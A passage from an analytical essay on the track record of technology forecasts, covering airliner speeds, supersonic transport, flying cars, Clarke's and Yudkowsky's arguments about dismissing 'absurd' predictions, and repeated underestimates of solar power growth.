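| 1960s | Boeing 707 and similar jets | 600 |
| 1970s to 1990s | Concorde, from 1976 | 1,350 |
| | Ordinary jets | 550–600 |
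| 2000s | Concorde, until 2003 | 1,350 |
| | Ordinary jets | 550–600 |
| 2010s and 2020s | Ordinary jets | 550–600 |

The speeds for the 1860s and 1960s come from Platt (1965), in *The Step to Man*; Concorde's speed comes from National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026); and today's speed comes from The Western Journal's *Government May Start Allowing Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026). The others are approximate cruising speeds.

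Airliners became six times as fast between the Trimotor of 1926 and the 707 of 1958, doubling in speed about every twelve and a half years. Passengers in 2026 still travel at about the speed of 1958, and sometimes a little slower. If the earlier rate had continued, they would be travelling at about 27,000 mph, fast enough to escape Earth's gravity.

Stine plotted speed records, which kept rising for another eight years. Yuri Gagarin reached orbital speed in April 1961, as Stine had expected, and the crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 mph in 1969. The Artemis II astronauts returned from the Moon in April 2026 at roughly the same speed. So the record curve also flattened, about a decade after the passenger curve, and its last decade of growth did not make ordinary travel any faster.

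In 1965 John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, wrote in *Science* that the acceleration in transport speeds "is finished". He argued that people switch from land transport to flying at about 100 mph, and that flight gives way to orbit at about 17,000 mph. He also thought that most of the social effects had already arrived, because jets had cut a journey round the world from months to about a day, and cutting it to six hours could never make as much difference. Platt was too pessimistic about trains, which now run at 217 mph in China, but his main judgement has held for sixty years.

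Transport speeds had risen smoothly for a long time, but it was a mistake to extend the trend. It had lasted because trains, propeller aircraft and jets arrived in succession, and each soon became cheap enough for large numbers of passengers. Extending it meant predicting another faster vehicle that many people could afford. The only candidate in 1961 was the rocket, which was fast enough but far too expensive.

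Forecasts based on physical limits can also fail. In the same article, Platt wrote that computers were approaching a natural limit because signals cannot travel faster than light, and that even a dramatic extension of their powers would hardly change people's lives as much as computers already had. The fastest computers are now more than 100 billion times as fast as those of 1965. Designers got around the limit by making components smaller so that signals had less far to travel, but vehicles cannot be shrunk in the same way because they have to fit passengers.

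### The American supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner bigger and faster than the Concorde, which Britain and France had agreed to build the year before. Boeing won the contract in 1966. Its final design would have carried more than 200 people at about 1,800 mph.

In 1967 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forecast that airlines would buy about 500 American supersonic transports (SSTs) by 1990, even if the planes could fly faster than sound only over water. By late 1969, 26 airlines had reserved places in the queue for 122 of them. Concorde's builders hoped to sell about 350. These forecasts seemed plausible because jets had largely replaced propeller aircraft on long routes within about ten years.

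A supersonic aircraft drags a cone of compressed air behind it, and people on the ground hear the edge of this cone as a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft throughout its supersonic flight, over a strip that may be 40 to 60 miles wide. To test whether people would tolerate this, the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for six months in 1964. According to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*, residents made more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and filed over 5,000 damage claims. The share who said they could live with the booms indefinitely fell from 91% to 73%. The FAA pointed to the 73% as good news, but the decline suggested that people were not getting used to the booms.

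The physicist William Shurcliff led organised opposition to the planned American supersonic airliner, and economists doubted that it would ever pay for itself. Congress ended its funding in 1971, after the country had spent about $1 billion. Two years later the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over American land.

New Atlas' *FAA updates regulations for new supersonic age* claims that the US ban on overland supersonic flight was partly revenge, because Americans did not want Concorde to succeed where Boeing had failed. But the FAA had already proposed the ban in April 1970, when the country was still paying for its own supersonic transport. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency adopted the ban in 1973 because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom.

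The ban shut Concorde out of many possible routes, and the rise in oil prices that began in late 1973 hurt it further. Britain and France built 20 Concordes, including prototypes and test aircraft. Of these, 14 entered service, all with the two countries' national airlines, which was 4% of the number the builders had hoped to sell. The American forecast was for 500 sales, and there were none.

### Flying cars on paper and in the air

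People predicted flying cars for decades before the jet age. In 1933 Eugene Vidal, who ran civil aviation for the US government, proposed a $700 aeroplane for the ordinary family. In 1940 Henry Ford said, "Mark my word: a combination airplane and motorcar is coming." In 1951 *Popular Mechanics* described a two-person helicopter small enough to land on a lawn and able to burn anything from stove oil to aviation petrol. The forecast was transformative, but many people did not find it outlandish. Turchin, who grew up in the 1960s, remembers being convinced that personal flying machines were coming soon.

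Engineers did build some flying cars. The aircraft company Convair flew a car with detachable wings in 1947 and hoped to sell 160,000. A prototype ran out of fuel and crashed that November, reportedly because the pilot had looked at the car's fuel gauge instead of the aircraft's, and Convair dropped the project. Moulton Taylor's Aerocar, whose wings folded into a trailer it could tow, first flew in 1949 and received government certification in 1956. A manufacturer agreed to mass-produce it if Taylor could find 500 buyers, but he found about half that many, and only six Aerocars were built.

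The market for ordinary light aircraft was similarly disappointing. American companies built more than 30,000 in 1946, expecting returning military pilots and their families to buy them, but only about 3,500 in 1949.

### Five obstacles

A flying car needs a lot of energy, especially if it takes off vertically. It stays up by pushing air down, and a small rotor has to push less air faster, which takes more power. In theory, a one-tonne machine needs at least 69 kilowatts to hover on a rotor ten metres across. If its rotors have to fit in the space above a small car, about four square metres, it needs at least 310 kilowatts. A car needs about 15 kilowatts to cruise on a motorway. A helicopter does better once it is moving, but a four-seat Robinson R44 still gets only about 8 miles to the gallon, a third of what a typical car gets.

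The same physics also makes these aircraft noisy, because fast-moving blades and air are loud. Even people who enjoyed having a helicopter would have disliked the noise of fifty neighbours commuting in theirs. Electric aircraft with several slow-turning propellers are much quieter. In tests with NASA, the American company Joby measured about 45 decibels on the ground with its aircraft flying 500 metres up, which city street noise would mostly drown out.

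Flying also takes more skill than driving. American pilots need at least 40 hours of training for a private licence, and most take longer. They also can't pull over when the weather turns bad. Private aviation has about one fatal accident per 100,000 flying hours. At 150 mph that is one per 15 million miles, while American roads have about one death per 80 million miles. Commuters with less training and less interest in flying would probably crash more often.

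American manufacturers were also liable for accidents in aircraft they had built decades earlier, and the cost of claims rose steeply in the 1980s. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in 1986. The industry's output fell from almost 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994, when Congress barred most lawsuits over aircraft more than 18 years old. Production recovered only to about 3,300 in 2007, so lawsuits explain at most part of the collapse. Higher interest rates and a large supply of durable second-hand aircraft probably mattered too.

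The last obstacle, air traffic control, would become serious only if the others were solved. More than 110 million Americans drive to work. If one in a hundred flew instead, they would add over a million flights every morning. Controllers now handle about 45,000 flights a day, so software would have to take over most of the work.

### Did energy and regulation stop progress?

The engineer J. Storrs Hall thinks that flying cars were feasible and that society gave up on them. In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018, reissued 2021), he says the usable energy available to civilisation grew by about 7% a year for some two or three centuries, a trend he calls the Henry Adams curve after the American historian who wrote about it. He says this lasted until the 1970s, when energy use per person in the United States stopped rising. He blames regulation, lawsuits and a cultural hostility to energy, which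 he argues stifled both nuclear power and private aviation.

Hall also rated how fully the technologies predicted by science fiction writers and futurists of the 1960s had come true, and plotted the ratings against the energy each technology would need. Predictions of technologies that needed little energy, such as pocket telephones and computers, had mostly been met or exceeded. Predictions of those that needed the most, such as flying cars and space travel for ordinary people, had mostly failed.

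Energy use per American did stop rising. According to the US Energy Information Administration, it grew from about 100 million British thermal units in 1850 to about 357 million in 1973, was still about 350 million in 2000, and is now around 280 million. Hall's figure of 7% annual growth is harder to confirm. Energy use per person grew by only about 1% a year between 1850 and 1970, and Hall reaches 7% by adding population growth and improvements in efficiency. Population growth doesn't increase the energy each person has for uses such as flying to work.

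The timing also doesn't fit the end of rising transport speeds. Airliners stopped getting faster around 1958, some fifteen years before energy use per person stopped rising. Aviation didn't run short of energy afterwards either. American jet fuel consumption rose by about 60% between 1973 and 2019, and airlines used that fuel and much more efficient aircraft to carry more than six times as much traffic at the same speed.

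Hall's plot fits nuclear power and space colonies, and it is consistent with the panel's finding that Herman Kahn's predictions about computing and communications were the most accurate on his list. But Hall chose the predictions and scored them himself, knowing the results. Predictions that need a lot of energy also tend to involve moving heavy things at high speed, which is expensive and dangerous however much energy is available. Forecasts that need little energy can also fail. Simon's predictions for 1967 needed only a computer, and none of them came true on time.

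His case against regulation is stronger for small aircraft than for fast ones. The liability crisis did damage, and certifying a new design is slow and expensive. But the light aircraft market collapsed in the late 1940s, long before either problem became severe, and the Aerocar was certified but could not find 500 buyers. Flying cars have not become common in any country with looser rules. Congress cancelled the American SST two years before the ban. Concorde was allowed to cross the Atlantic at full speed, and governments had paid for its development, but no airline outside Britain and France bought one.

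### What speed costs

The rival explanation is that flying faster stopped being worth the money. At cruising altitude, sound travels at about 660 mph. As an aircraft approaches that speed, shock waves form on its wings and drag climbs steeply, which is why airliners settled at 550 to 600 mph. A Boeing 747 gets about 17 pounds of lift for each pound of drag. Concorde got about 7 at full speed, and it burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger-mile as a 747.

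Each doubling of speed saves half as much time as the one before. A flight of 3,500 miles takes 23 hours at 150 mph. Doubling the speed to 300 mph saves almost 12 hours, doubling it again saves about 6, and going from 600 to 1,200 mph saves just under 3. Travellers also spend several hours getting to and from airports, which a faster aircraft doesn't shorten. If a supersonic ticket costs $1,000 more and saves three and a half hours, it makes sense only for someone who would pay nearly $290 to save an hour. Some travellers would pay that, but most choose the cheaper seat.

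Airlines therefore competed on price. Americans paid about 5.5 cents a mile to fly in 1950, or roughly 75 cents in today's money, and now pay roughly 20 cents. Heinlein's cent a mile would be about 14 cents today, so his fare forecast was much more accurate than his speed forecast. This explanation fits the dates better than Hall's does, since drag and ticket prices were already limiting speed when energy use was still growing.

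### Supersonic jets and air taxis in late 2026

The American ban on supersonic flight over land is still in force. An executive order of June 2025 told the FAA to repeal it, though the Adam Smith Institute's *Supersonic again* says the order itself lifted the ban. In June 2026 the agency proposed a replacement rule that would let aircraft exceed the speed of sound over land if the boom raised the pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about an eighteenth of the rise caused by Concorde's boom. According to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026), the FAA aims to finish this rule and another on take-off and landing noise by mid-2027. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* reports that Congress was still considering a bill on the subject in August.

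One way to meet the limit is to fly only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air above, so the shock wave from an aircraft at moderate supersonic speed bends upwards before it reaches the ground. In still air this works up to about 760 mph, perhaps a quarter faster than ordinary jets. The White House's promise to cut New York to Los Angeles from five and a half hours to three would require a much higher speed. NASA is testing another approach with the X-59, an experimental aircraft whose shape softens the boom to a thump. It first flew faster than sound on 5 June, according to The News International's *NASA’s X-59 quiet supersonic jet crosses the US from California to Florida*, but NASA has yet to fly it over communities to see how people react.

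Boom Supersonic, a company in Colorado, is the only serious contender to build a supersonic airliner. Its Overture would carry 60 to 80 passengers at about 1,100 mph, at fares similar to business class. The established engine makers declined to supply it, so Boom is developing its own engine and first ran its core on 21 November. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) reports 130 orders and pre-orders, slightly more than the number of places airlines had reserved for the American SST. Boom aimed to enter service in 2029, but its founder now says it might be a year or two later. The chief executive of United, one of the customers, puts the odds of success at 50-50. The Adam Smith Institute argues that a fleet of a hundred could take much of the premium market between London and New York. That may well be right, but nearly all other passengers would still fly at 600 mph.

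Electric air taxis are the nearest thing to a flying car. They take off vertically, but they don't drive on roads and companies don't intend them for private owners. Uber's air taxi division expected to start services in 2023. Joby bought the division in 2021 and aimed for 2024, and manufacturers later moved their dates to 2025 and 2026. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that nobody had bought a ticket by 1 December 2026 and that no such aircraft had earned the FAA's type certificate, which a design needs before it can enter normal commercial service. Joby and its rival Archer now expect to carry their first passengers in 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*).

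Planetizen's *Passengers in New York, California lift off in air taxis* (2026) reports instead that Archer and another company, Beta, have already begun carrying passengers. That seems to be a misreading of the permits, which the FAA issues for demonstrations and market surveys. AVweb's *Archer Begins Midnight Flight Testing in Los Angeles* describes test flights there, and Archer's pilots had not yet switched from vertical to forward flight. China has moved faster, and in 2023 its regulators certified EHang's pilotless two-seater, which is suited to short sightseeing trips.

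Air traffic control is already delaying air taxis, even at a very small scale. Orlando's airport had planned to open an air taxi terminal by 2028 and now aims for 2030. The FAA is still working out how to keep the new aircraft apart from airliners, according to Daleo in *Joby, Orlando International Airport Inaugurate Air Taxi Vertipad*. If the services start, passengers will ride with a professional pilot between a few fixed landing sites. New York Airways offered much the same service by helicopter, between Manhattan and the city's airports, from the 1950s until it went bankrupt in 1979.

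## The defenders' case that true forecasts also sounded absurd

People who defend strange forecasts start with changes that did happen, even though clever people had argued beforehand that they could not. They can still accept that the forecasts of moving sidewalks, orbiting colonies and an American supersonic airliner failed.

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made the best-known collection of such people in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which grew out of essays he began in 1958, according to the Arthur C. Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke*. He sorted bad dismissals into two kinds. A critic guilty of a "failure of nerve" has all the facts he needs but can't accept where they lead. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints much of Clarke's chapter on this kind. A critic guilty of a "failure of imagination" reasons correctly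 from what people know but doesn't allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) has extracts on this second kind. Of the five critics below, only Comte belongs to it.

| Critic | Reason for the dismissal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Auguste Comte, philosopher, 1835 | Astronomers could never learn what stars are made of | From about 1860 they read it from starlight with the spectroscope |
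| William Pickering, astronomer, a few years after the first aeroplanes | An aeroplane would need 470 horsepower to reach 100 mph | A French aeroplane did it in 1912 with about 140 |
| A. W. Bickerton, professor, 1926 | Nitroglycerine has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape the Earth | Fuel can burn near the ground, and only the payload has to escape |
| J. W. Campbell, astronomer, 1941 | A return trip to the Moon would take a million tons of rocket per pound of payload | Apollo took about a quarter of a ton |
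| Vannevar Bush, head of US wartime research, 1945 | Nobody knew how to land a missile on a chosen city 3,000 miles away | The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 |

Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he assumed a wasteful route and a very slow acceleration. A rocket's take-off weight grows exponentially with the total speed it must gain, so overestimating that speed by a factor of about 2.8 made his rocket a million times too heavy. Bush hardly belongs on the list, because he called such a missile impossible only "for many years", and it took nearly twelve.

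Clarke's law, drawn from these cases, is that a distinguished but elderly scientist "is almost certainly right" when he calls something possible and "very probably wrong" when he calls something impossible. Clarke never counted the impossibility claims that held up, so the law is a guess. He also concluded that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. That is hard to refute, since any failure, such as the lack of a Moon base, can be explained by saying that people did not want it enough.

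### Newcomb on flight

Clarke's most famous case is Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer. According to Today in Science History, his essay on flying machines appeared in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. Newcomb (1906) reprinted it in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. He thought nobody could build a practical machine for long flights from "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force", and he considered this as well demonstrated as any physical fact.

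Newcomb claimed that successful flight needed a great discovery, such as a way to cancel gravity, and that clever engineering would not be enough. Clarke acknowledged that Newcomb had not ruled out flight for ever. Newcomb's book calls it "not impossible" that the twentieth century would reveal natural forces able to carry people between continents faster than a bird. The magazine version had said "quite likely".

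Newcomb's main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine raises its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so a design that works as a toy will fail at the size of a man. He granted that changing the design evades this law, and then joked about harnessing hummingbirds. He also asked how a pilot could ever land, since a machine that slows down falls. But the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had landed his gliders about 2,000 times in the 1890s. Newcomb also considered only steam and electric power, although petrol engines were already driving cars. The Wrights used wood, cloth, wire and a 12-horsepower petrol engine, and by October 1905 they had flown 24 miles. Newcomb's own reasoning was flawed, which makes this a real failure of nerve.

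Clarke exaggerated, though, when he wrote that scientists were almost unanimous against heavier-than-air flight. Newcomb was responding to a failed trial by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian, and mentioned Alexander Graham Bell's optimism and the inventor Hiram Maxim's experiments. Informed people disagreed about flight, as they did about Goddard.

### Rutherford on atomic energy

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine", according to *The Times*, quoted in Today in Science History. Clarke calls this a failure of imagination because Rutherford did not foresee a reaction that would release more energy than it took to start.

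Newspapers reported the speech differently. The *Calgary Daily Herald*, quoted in the Wikiquote entry *Ernest Rutherford*, reported him as saying that people could not hope to get practical energy "in this way", that the knowledge might be useful some day, and that "there is no indication of it yet". He was discussing the bombardment of atoms with protons from a new accelerator at his Cambridge laboratory. Each lithium nucleus that split released a lot of energy, but at the voltages then available only about one proton in a billion split a nucleus, so the process returned less than a ten-millionth of the energy put in. Backreaction (2011) compares getting energy this way to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and judges the remark perfectly reasonable in context. Rutherford also had hype to counter. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance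 of being Ernest* quotes a newspaper's claim, made after his laboratory split the atom, that the electrical power available to mankind might be multiplied 160 times.

Rutherford was right about bombardment with protons and about the evidence in 1933. If he meant that nuclear power would never come, Enrico Fermi's team proved him wrong within a decade by starting the first chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. He probably didn't mean that, since Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he understood how much energy the atom held and feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace.

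Clarke went further and wrote that no scientist could have predicted the chain reaction, but the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard did. He thought of one driven by neutrons within weeks of reading the report of Rutherford's speech in *The Times*, and applied for a patent in 1934, before anyone knew of a suitable element.

### The New York Times on rockets

The 1920 editorial about Goddard was worse than the passage the newspaper later withdrew. Motherboard quotes its claim that a rocket working in a vacuum would "deny a fundamental law of dynamics", something only "Dr. Einstein and his chosen dozen" were licensed to do. In its 1969 correction, the newspaper said that "further investigation and experimentation" had confirmed Newton. Goddard had already fired rockets in a vacuum chamber and described the results in the treatise that the editorial mocked, but the correction, as Astronautics Now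 points out, leaves the impression that the matter was settled only after 1920.

This is the clearest blunder of the three but the weakest evidence about experts, because the writer was an anonymous journalist, not a scientist.

### Would the truth have sounded absurd?

Clarke's cases are dismissals by particular people. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, made the argument general. Rejecting whatever sounds absurd is often a good heuristic, since people who claim to have seen water flow uphill are usually wrong. Yudkowsky described three situations in which it misleads:

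1. People know the underlying laws and can calculate the answer. Most objects fall, but anyone who knows why can work out that a helium balloon will rise.
2. People have other abstract evidence, such as a body of studies, and ignore it because its conclusion sounds wrong.
3. The things that make a claim sound normal are themselves changing. Yudkowsky thinks this is true of society over periods of fifty years.

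He mentions Lee de Forest, a radio inventor whom prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913 partly for saying that people would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic. AT&T engineers did so in 1915.

In a companion post, *Stranger Than History*, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine hearing two lists of claims in 1901. The invented list includes a future in which people think it evil to jail thieves instead of spanking them, and the true list includes a universal speed limit of 670,616,629.2 miles per hour, with lengths that change near that speed. Someone in 1901 would have had trouble telling which list was real. Yudkowsky concludes that people have to examine a forecast in technical depth, because "surface absurdity counts for nothing". He still thinks some forecasts can be ruled out, and notes that no event of the twentieth century broke the law of conservation of energy.

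Readers raised two good objections. One reader pointed out that physicists had been discussing length contraction since 1889, so the universal speed limit would have sounded much less crazy to informed people than to the public. Yudkowsky agreed that specialists who follow a field closely often see such things coming. That supports his advice to study the details, but it also means some of his examples of absurd truths were never outlandish. Another reader objected that most things that would have sounded silly in 1901 really were silly.

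The second objection matters for Yudkowsky's boldest claim, that crying "absurd" has done worse than "maximum entropy", which means spreading probability evenly over the possibilities. For a forecast that either comes true or doesn't, that is 50% each way. Whether he is right depends on how often absurd forecasts succeed. Under the logarithmic rule, a standard way to score probabilities that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, a critic who gives every absurd forecast a 1% chance does worse than someone who always says 50% only if more than about 15% of the forecasts come true. For a critic who says one in a thousand, the threshold is about 10%. A critic who gives them no chance at all does worse as soon as one comes true. Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds against Newcomb's kind of certainty, but he doesn't supply the base rate needed to show that it holds against someone who merely says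 "very unlikely".

### Feasible, but not on time

After tracking down many old predictions, Luke Muehlhauser reports in *Futurism's Track Record* his impression that educated opinion "almost always massively underestimates" what will be technically feasible. He thinks futurists do much better on feasibility as long as they respect known physics, but they tend to expect things too soon. Like everyone else, they are poor at foreseeing social consequences or which inventions people will buy. He presents all of these as impressions and says that a systematic survey would be nice but expensive.

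One reason to discount them is that a single demonstration can prove that something works, while no amount of waiting can prove that it never will, so the futurists' record on feasibility can only improve with time. Feasibility also isn't enough to make a transformative forecast true. Convair's flying car flew, and Concorde crossed the Atlantic for 27 years, yet the forecasts of a family aircraft in every garage and supersonic travel for ordinary passengers failed. If Muehlhauser is right, a reader should seldom believe that a strange machine is impossible, but should still doubt that it will soon change how people live.

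### Why half right might be enough

In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, his answer to Tyler Cowen, Holden Karnofsky reports that Asimov and Clarke got a little under half of their judged predictions right and Heinlein about a third. Karnofsky calls the three writers "mediocre" but argues that this is good enough, since many of their predictions were not obvious and they seem to have made them off the cuff. In 1964, for example, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars.

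Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but he thinks they could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. In his view, only a lack of that ability would justify ignoring their successors. He expects recent forecasts about AI to do better because they draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers, thousands of hours of analysis and training in calibration. But even if they are no better than Asimov's, or are "basically crap" like Heinlein's, he thinks the possibility that AI will make this the most important century deserves to be taken seriously.

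The effort put into a forecast is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems. The International Atomic Energy Agency's forecasters were careful professionals with good data, and they overestimated nuclear capacity tenfold. It's also unclear whether a hit rate for predictions about telephones and space probes applies to a claim that the whole economy will be transformed. A prediction can be non-obvious without being outlandish, and an average over both kinds is weak evidence about the strangest ones.

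### Matthews's change of mind

In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Dylan Matthews recalls a 2015 conference of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He expected talk of malaria nets and animal welfare, but most of his conversations were about the dangers of AI. He wrote an article for the news site Vox worrying that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement. He now thinks it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong, because AI has become enormously important.

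Matthews gave up two rules of thumb. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream institutions would be responding, with computer scientists issuing joint statements and insurers making preparations. He now thinks those institutions are worse at prediction, or less interested in it, than he had supposed. He had also distrusted anything that required many imaginative leaps. He could think about self-driving cars, which companies were already testing, but not about a machine that could outsmart a person.

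He still thinks such speculation is "fraught with difficulties", and points to the Extropians, a group of technological optimists whose forecasts went badly wrong. He now responds to forecasts of 30% annual economic growth with "extreme skepticism", whereas in 2015 he would have dismissed them outright.

Matthews is unusually open about his mistake, but he now works for the grant-maker that Karnofsky used to run, which has long funded work on AI risk. He also says he doesn't remember everyone he met in 2015, and the three people he names became prominent in AI. His other evidence comes from short-range forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, projected in 2024 that AI infrastructure investment would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews puts the likely figure at $650–700 billion. Aschenbrenner's projection is impressive, but it doesn't test the forecasts of catastrophe that bothered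 Matthews in 2015.

### How far the examples reach

The aeroplane alone refutes the rule that whatever sounds impossible to an eminent scientist will never happen, and Clarke's collection includes several such counterexamples. But the collection doesn't show how many other forecasts sounded just as absurd and really were. His best examples of failed imagination are transformations that nobody had forecast, such as X-rays, which he says not even the most daring prophet had suggested. They are a good reason to expect something strange in the next fifty years, but they don't support any particular strange prediction.

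The defenders have a stronger version of the argument. In the earlier invented example, 5% of outlandish forecasts and 20% of sober ones came true, but people made 16 times as many outlandish ones, so just under 6% of all forecasts came true. Learning that a forecast sounds outlandish lowers its chance of coming true only to 5%. Yudkowsky would then be nearly right that absurdity is no evidence, because almost every forecast sounds absurd. The sceptics would also be right that a given outlandish forecast is almost certainly false.

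### The reply from high stakes

Defenders can accept a 5% chance and still argue that it justifies preparing. Spending $1 million to prepare for an event with a 5% chance of happening pays off on average if the preparation would save more than $20 million if the event happened. That is a low threshold for a change that might affect billions of people. Karnofsky makes this kind of argument when he says people should give the possibility much more attention, which does not require it to be likely.

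This is a good argument for looking into a forecast, which takes little effort, but a weaker one for acting on it. Any forecaster can claim enormous stakes, and anyone who prepared for every such forecast would soon run out of money. If the true chance is one in a thousand, preparing is worthwhile only if it would save at least 1,000 times its cost when the forecast comes true. It also has to be the right preparation, which is doubtful if Muehlhauser is correct that nobody foresees the social consequences of new technology very well.

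Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* describes a man who hears that humans evolved from monkeys, finds it absurd and stops thinking. He is making a mistake, but nobody can look into everything, so everyone has to stop somewhere. The essay rejects the suggestion that other people will correct whoever stops too early as a coward's way out. It makes sense to keep investigating longer when the stakes are higher. In the early 1970s, American utilities went well beyond investigating forecasts of electricity demand and ordered reactors as if the forecasts were certain.

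## Official forecasts that underestimated large changes

Dylan Matthews concluded that mainstream institutions are worse at prediction than he had thought. If official and expert bodies regularly underestimate large changes, a forecast that goes far beyond the official view deserves more credit than sceptics give it. The best evidence of such underestimates comes from solar power.

### Solar projections by edition

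The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared the reports' solar projections with actual installations. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017), he had data from 13 editions and found that every one since 2002 had assumed "the sector would hardly grow or even contract". On his chart, actual additions climb steeply, while the projections branch off as a series of nearly flat lines, each starting higher than the last.

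| Published | IEA projection for solar | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | 180 GW by early 2015 and about 2,200 GW by the end of 2024 |
| Early 2016 | About 50 GW a year, then levelling out | About 75 GW in 2016 and 100 GW in 2017 |
| 2017 | Roughly 75 GW a year on average to 2040 | More than 100 GW in every year since 2018 |
| 2018 | Additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 664 GW in 2025 |
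| November 2026 | 3,600 GW from 2026 to 2031, or 600 GW a year | Not yet known |

The Energy Watch Group, a network of scientists and politicians who favour renewable energy, pointed out the first of these errors in 2015. The early 2016 figure comes from ScienceAlert and the 2018 one from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In 2025 China alone installed 382 GW, more than four times the 2018 edition's forecast for the whole world's additions in 2035.

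The world added about half a gigawatt of solar in 2002. SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026) reports that it added 664 GW in 2025. That implies average growth of about 37% a year, or a doubling about every two years and three months. A forecast of such growth would have seemed outlandish in 2002.

The IEA says its long-range projections are scenarios, not forecasts. The one Hoekstra used, the New Policies Scenario, assumed governments would carry out only the policies they had announced. Many solar subsidies had an end date, so solar additions in the scenario levelled off when the subsidies ran out. This is a fair defence of any single edition, but governments kept extending or replacing their subsidies, and after ten editions the agency could have expected them to do so again.

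The agency also publishes short-range forecasts, which are meant to predict what will happen, and those have been too low as well. Evans (2021), in *IEA raises growth forecast for wind and solar by another 25%*, reported that the agency had raised its forecast by 25% in six months. Its forecast of growth in 2021 was nearly 40% higher than the one it had made a year earlier.

The newest IEA forecast, reported by Touriño Jacobo (2026) in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, is again roughly flat, with a yearly average slightly below what the world built in 2025. The IEA and SolarPower Europe, the industry's association, count somewhat differently, which may explain part of the gap. This time SolarPower Europe also expects no growth, and forecasts that installations will fall by 8% in 2026, to 612 GW. pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW* describes this as the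 first contraction in over two decades and attributes most of it to a change of policy in China. Growth had already slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The IEA may be right this time, as anyone who predicts a plateau every year eventually will be.

### How a flat line justifies itself

*A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, describes how the error recurred. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest data but did not change the trend it projected from there.

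Assuming that annual additions will stay flat greatly slows the forecast fall in cost, even though the assumption looks cautious. Under Wright's law, the cost of many manufactured goods falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. For solar panels, the fall has been about 20% or a little more. Suppose the world has 100 GW of panels and adds 25 GW a year. The total doubles after 4 years, again after 8 more, and a third time after another 16, so costs take 28 years to fall by about half. If additions grow by 30% a year instead, the same three doublings take less than nine years. A modeller who assumes flat additions will therefore find that solar stays expensive, which is in turn a reason to expect flat additions. The forecasts for the Space Shuttle were also circular, but they were too optimistic.

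Many modellers also set a floor on how far costs could fall. Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, found that solar costs had repeatedly fallen below these floors. They collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none was more than 6%. Costs fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that is a fall of about 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate and 46% at 6% a year.

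Asking specialists directly doesn't seem to work better. Meng, Way, Verdolini and Anadon (2021) compared forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies from expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of likely costs, and from simple statistical models, which extrapolate costs from either time or cumulative output. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often, and their middle estimates were closer. But both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies.

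Wright's law predicts what something will cost if people make a given amount of it, but not how much they will make, so Way and his colleagues had to choose assumptions about how fast solar would spread. The law does not always hold, either. American reactors became more expensive as utilities built more of them.

### The 900,000 mobile phones

According to the most commonly told story of an expert underestimate, AT&T asked the consulting firm McKinsey in the early 1980s how many mobile phones there would be in 2000, McKinsey said 900,000, and AT&T stayed out of the business.

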